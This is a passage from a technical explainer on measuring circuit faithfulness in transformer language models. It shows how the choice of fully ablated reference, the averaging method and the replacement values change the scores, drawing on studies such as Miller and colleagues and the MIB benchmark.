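The numerator is the circuit's shortfall, which doesn't depend on the reference. A lower m(∅) enlarges only the denominator, so any shortfall or excess looks smaller. The effect is slight for a circuit that nearly matches the full model and large for a poor one. The ranking of circuits within one experiment stays the same, but a researcher who accepts circuits scoring above 0.8 would reject the first circuit with m(∅) = 0.5 and accept it with m(∅) = −2.

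A negative m(∅) means that the fully ablated model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. The remaining biases may favour the wrong answer, or the replacement values may, as when they come from a prompt with the two names' roles swapped. In the second case m(∅) is close to −m(M), as in the last row, and a circuit that gives both answers equal logits scores 0.5. The circuit in the last column scores 0.38 even though it favours the wrong answer by 1 logit, so it would be a mistake to read its score as "38% of the behaviour".

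### Scores below 0 and above 1

If the full model beats the fully ablated model, a circuit scores below 0 when it does worse than the fully ablated model and above 1 when it does better than the full model. The three-unit network has circuits of both kinds. In the table, the units outside each circuit are set to zero, and m is either A's lead on A inputs or accuracy on all inputs.

| Circuit | A's lead on A inputs | Faithfulness by lead | Accuracy | Faithfulness by accuracy |
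|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |
| a | 3 | 1.25 | 33.3% | 0 |
| a and b | 2.8 | 1.13 | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| b and c | 0.6 | −0.25 | 93.3% | 0.90 |
| a, b and c | 2.6 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Unit a alone scores 1.25 on A inputs because its circuit leaves out the misfires of b and c. But that circuit answers A to every input, so it can't tell A inputs from the others. Units b and c together score −0.25 on A inputs, yet they classify 93.3% of all inputs correctly. If m is recall of A, the formula is undefined, because the full and the fully ablated network both score 1 and the denominator is zero.

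Published circuits can also score far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest a reading that later words rule out. Its m was the difference in logits between continuations that fit the two readings. The circuit for one sentence type scored 0.20, and the circuit for another scored 3.48. The paper describes the second score as a logit difference more than 300% higher than the full model's, but the score compares the circuit's and the full model's distances from the fully ablated model. If m(M) were 1 and m(∅) were 0.5, a score of 3.48 would mean m(C) = 2.24, a little over twice the full model's value.

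### Averaging before or after dividing

With many prompts, a researcher can average m first and then divide, or calculate a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose the full model scores 4 above the fully ablated model on one prompt and 0.1 above it on another, while the circuit scores 3 above it on the first and 1 above it on the second. Dividing the averages gives 4/4.1 = 0.98. Averaging the ratios gives (0.75 + 10)/2 = 5.4, and almost all of that comes from the second prompt, where the full and ablated models barely differ.

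Miller and colleagues found this effect in the best-known circuit, Wang and colleagues' 26 heads for the indirect-object task. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Those percentages divide m(C) by m(M), which assumes m(∅) = 0, so they become very large when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits and m(M) is close to zero.

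*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also calculates a ratio for each prompt, but it subtracts the logit difference of the fully ablated model and takes all replacement values from a prompt with a different answer. According to the paper, this normalisation typically keeps scores between 0 and 1. This choice of reference helps keep the denominator away from zero. If the full model prefers the right answer by only 0.1 and the fully ablated model prefers the other answer by 3, the denominator is still 3.1.

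### Which model counts as empty

The formula also assumes that the fully ablated model is the one the circuit test would produce for an empty circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does not meet this assumption. It proposes circuits of feed-forward neurons for arithmetic and tests each one by setting the other neurons from layer 16 onwards to their means, leaving all attention heads and earlier neurons intact. But it measures m(∅) with every head and every neuron set to its mean.

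A circuit with no neurons in it would therefore keep all the heads and the early layers, and could score well above 0. Suppose m is 1 for the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated, and 0.6 with only the late neurons ablated. The empty circuit then scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A circuit with m = 0.9 scores 0.88 against the fully ablated reference used in published work, and 0.75 against the model without late neurons. The second score is the fairer measure of what the chosen neurons add.

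Even with a matching reference, m(∅) depends on what replaces the ablated values. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model was right about 33% of the time when every component was set to its mean, but 0% of the time when every value came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those values always pointed to a wrong answer.

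They compare the 33% to random guessing. A constant answer is likelier, since every prompt ends in the same word, and a constant answer would also be right a third of the time if the three sports are equally common. The circuit also scored 0% with borrowed values. This result doesn't refute the circuit, because the researchers who proposed it wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the whole mechanism.

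### How far the method moves the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies in 2024 and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, whether they ablated whole components or single connections, which replacement values they used, and which positions in the text they ablated. They also differed in whether they destroyed the signal in a normal run or restored it in a corrupted one, and whether they intervened on the circuit or on everything outside it.

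Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially, and the median was well over 100% when they ablated only at the specified positions. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and so did replacing activations with values taken from another input. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

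The version with the median above 100% best matches the original hypothesis, so a reader can't dismiss it as an unfair test. Scores also varied across prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the good average came partly from high and low scores cancelling out.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, an earlier comparison, measured the effect of restoring components. It corrupts the prompt, restores one component's normal output, and expresses the recovery as a share of the gap between the normal and corrupted runs. The corrupted run thus takes the place of m(∅). The study corrupted prompts either by adding strong random noise to the embeddings of key words or by swapping those words for similar ones, such as one landmark for another.

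On 145 pairs of factual prompts, GPT-2 XL's recovery peaked in the early-middle feed-forward layers, and the peak was two to five times higher when the prompts were corrupted with noise than with swapped words. On the indirect-object task, noise made one early head in GPT-2 small look harmful, but swapped names never did. That head normally helps by signalling that a name has appeared before. The noise had largely destroyed its attention pattern, so the negative score came from the reference run.

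The reference can also make a harmful head hard to detect. With swapped names, the corrupted model gave the correct name a probability of 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. The study flagged heads whose effects were more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at about −0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two heads that suppress the correct name, had an effect of −0.022, so it was not flagged. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither suppressing head was detected. Both were detectable using the logit difference, which has no lower bound. The study therefore recommends using logit differences and swapped words where possible.

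### A shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, standardises most of these choices. It fixes the tasks, the models, and the counterfactual prompt that supplies replacement values for each test prompt. It uses the normalised score, with m as the difference in logits between the correct answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer.

They also argue that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that improve performance, and others want every component with a strong effect, harmful ones included. The benchmark therefore measures each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculates two areas over the proportion k of connections kept:

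CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness at that size. A high CPR is good, and so is a CMD near 0. A circuit that scores 1.25 by leaving out harmful units improves its method's CPR and worsens its CMD.

Randomly chosen circuits had a CMD of about 0.7 to 0.75. A method gets 0.75 if its circuits are no better than the fully ablated model until they contain half the connections, because the benchmark draws a straight line from that point to the full model. CMD also depends on the fully ablated model's score, m(∅), because its integrand is the circuit's shortfall divided by m(M) − m(∅). If the circuits' scores stayed the same, a change in m(∅) that doubled this difference would halve the CMD.

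Mueller and colleagues compared three kinds of replacement value by running the same search method with each, which estimates every connection's effect from gradients. They judged all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the AUROC for telling a known circuit's connections from the others, in a model they trained to implement that circuit.

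| Replacement used in the search | CMD, GPT-2 small, indirect object | CMD, Qwen-2.5, indirect object | CMD, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimised constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Counterfactual values gave the best CMD in every comparison, sometimes by a factor of ten. Mueller and colleagues expected this because a search that uses counterfactual values resembles the test. The last column fits their explanation, since the advantage disappears when the results are judged against a circuit known in advance. The differences in that column are small and come from a single model, so they don't show that the other two replacements are better. The benchmark also fixed its optimised constants before the search to save computation, whereas Li and Janson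 fit the constants and the circuit together.

### Faithful to which task?

Measuring a circuit against the fully ablated model credits it for all the machinery it contains, including general machinery that the model needs for every task. Suppose the metric m is 0 with everything ablated, 2 with only the general machinery intact, 3 with the circuit (which includes that machinery), and 4 for the full model. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.75, but its task-specific parts only raise m from 2 to 3, which is half the gap between the general machinery alone and the full model.

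*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that this is common. The study extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with up to four billion parameters, using two search methods. It ablated each circuit and compared the damage to the circuit's own task with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

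In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits of larger components shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. A researcher who tested only the addition circuit might credit it with arithmetic that depends mostly on these shared components. The neuron circuits are more specific but less stable. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical single-prompt circuit also belonged to the task's overall circuit.

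The study also measures necessity, defined as the accuracy after ablating a random set of units with the same size and make-up as the circuit, minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, all divided by the intact model's accuracy. (In this formula, ∅ means that no units are ablated, so it denotes the intact model.) Necessity was low for judging logical expressions true or false, and default answers could explain part of this. One model was only 57% accurate on that task before ablation. If half the expressions are true and the model always answers "true" once the circuit is ablated, its accuracy falls only to 50%, so necessity can be at most 7/57, or about 0.12.

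When the study repeated its zero-ablation experiments using mean ablation, the accuracy drops for circuits of larger components correlated at 0.97 with the original drops. The conclusion held, as the average difference between own-task and other-task damage rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points with one search method and from 5.4 to 6.9 points with the other.

This agreement is compatible with the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found. The study ablates only the circuit, which the selection rule limits to at most a fifth of the components, and leaves the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test ablates everything except the circuit, so the replacement values can disrupt the model in far more places.

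### Why zero ablation needs larger circuits

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, ran into that problem when they tried to cut circuits out of GPT-2 small and use them as separate models. Their algorithm works backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time. It measures how much further each ablation moves the predictions from the original model's, and removes the component permanently if the change is below a threshold.

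One of their tasks was to predict the third letter of an acronym, such as CEO after "Chief Executive Officer". With zero ablation, they could remove about 20% of the parameters (not counting the embeddings) before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, one extracted model with only two attention heads and all the feed-forward blocks was 33% smaller and still 100% accurate. Another, with three heads and six feed-forward blocks, was 66% smaller and 83.6% accurate.

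García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that zeroing a component is more likely than replacing it with its mean output to give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive. The search then has to keep components whose removal would disturb later ones, even if they contribute nothing specific to acronyms. Replacing a component with its mean leaves a constant behind, which the extracted model stores as a bias. The two-head model therefore consists of two heads, twelve feed-forward blocks and the average output of the 142 removed heads. The reduction is useful to an engineer, but an account of how GPT-2 small predicts acronyms "with two heads" should mention the averages.

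The models that kept all feed-forward blocks retained only 20% of the heads that an earlier manual study had identified for acronyms. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to heads with very small effects and partly to differences in ablation. Mean ablation discards a head if its mean output is a good enough substitute on this task, even if the head counts as important under another method.

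### Does the replacement define the question?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has chosen an ablation. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what makes the model choose the right name. Mueller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to counterfactual prompts. When the replacement values come from a prompt with a random new name, the task becomes choosing the right name over the random one.

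The choice between means and paired prompts follows the same pattern. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that its circuits, which it tests with means, aren't fully faithful by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing. But it also points out that if a component's output differs between pairs but is the same for both prompts in a pair, borrowing values within pairs changes nothing and the component looks unnecessary. Borrowing would therefore miss a component that tracks the sentence template, while a mean over all templates would reveal it.

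Li and Janson disagree, arguing that one replacement, the optimised constant, is best. They prove this for the question of how well the model could have performed without a component. Their argument is also a useful warning against treating all replacements as equally good, because a researcher who picks the ablation after seeing the scores can make almost any circuit look faithful.

However, the proof can't show that everyone who tests a circuit should ask that question. The two views conflict only if we assume that one question covers every use of circuits, and neither proofs nor benchmarks support that assumption.

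Using optimised constants doesn't remove the problem of the reference either. Suppose that, with zero ablation, the loss relative to the full model is 5 with everything ablated and 1 with the circuit intact, for a faithfulness of 0.8. If optimised constants lower these losses to 0.7 and 0.2, the circuit's loss is five times smaller, but its faithfulness falls to 0.71 because the fully ablated model's loss shrinks by a larger factor.
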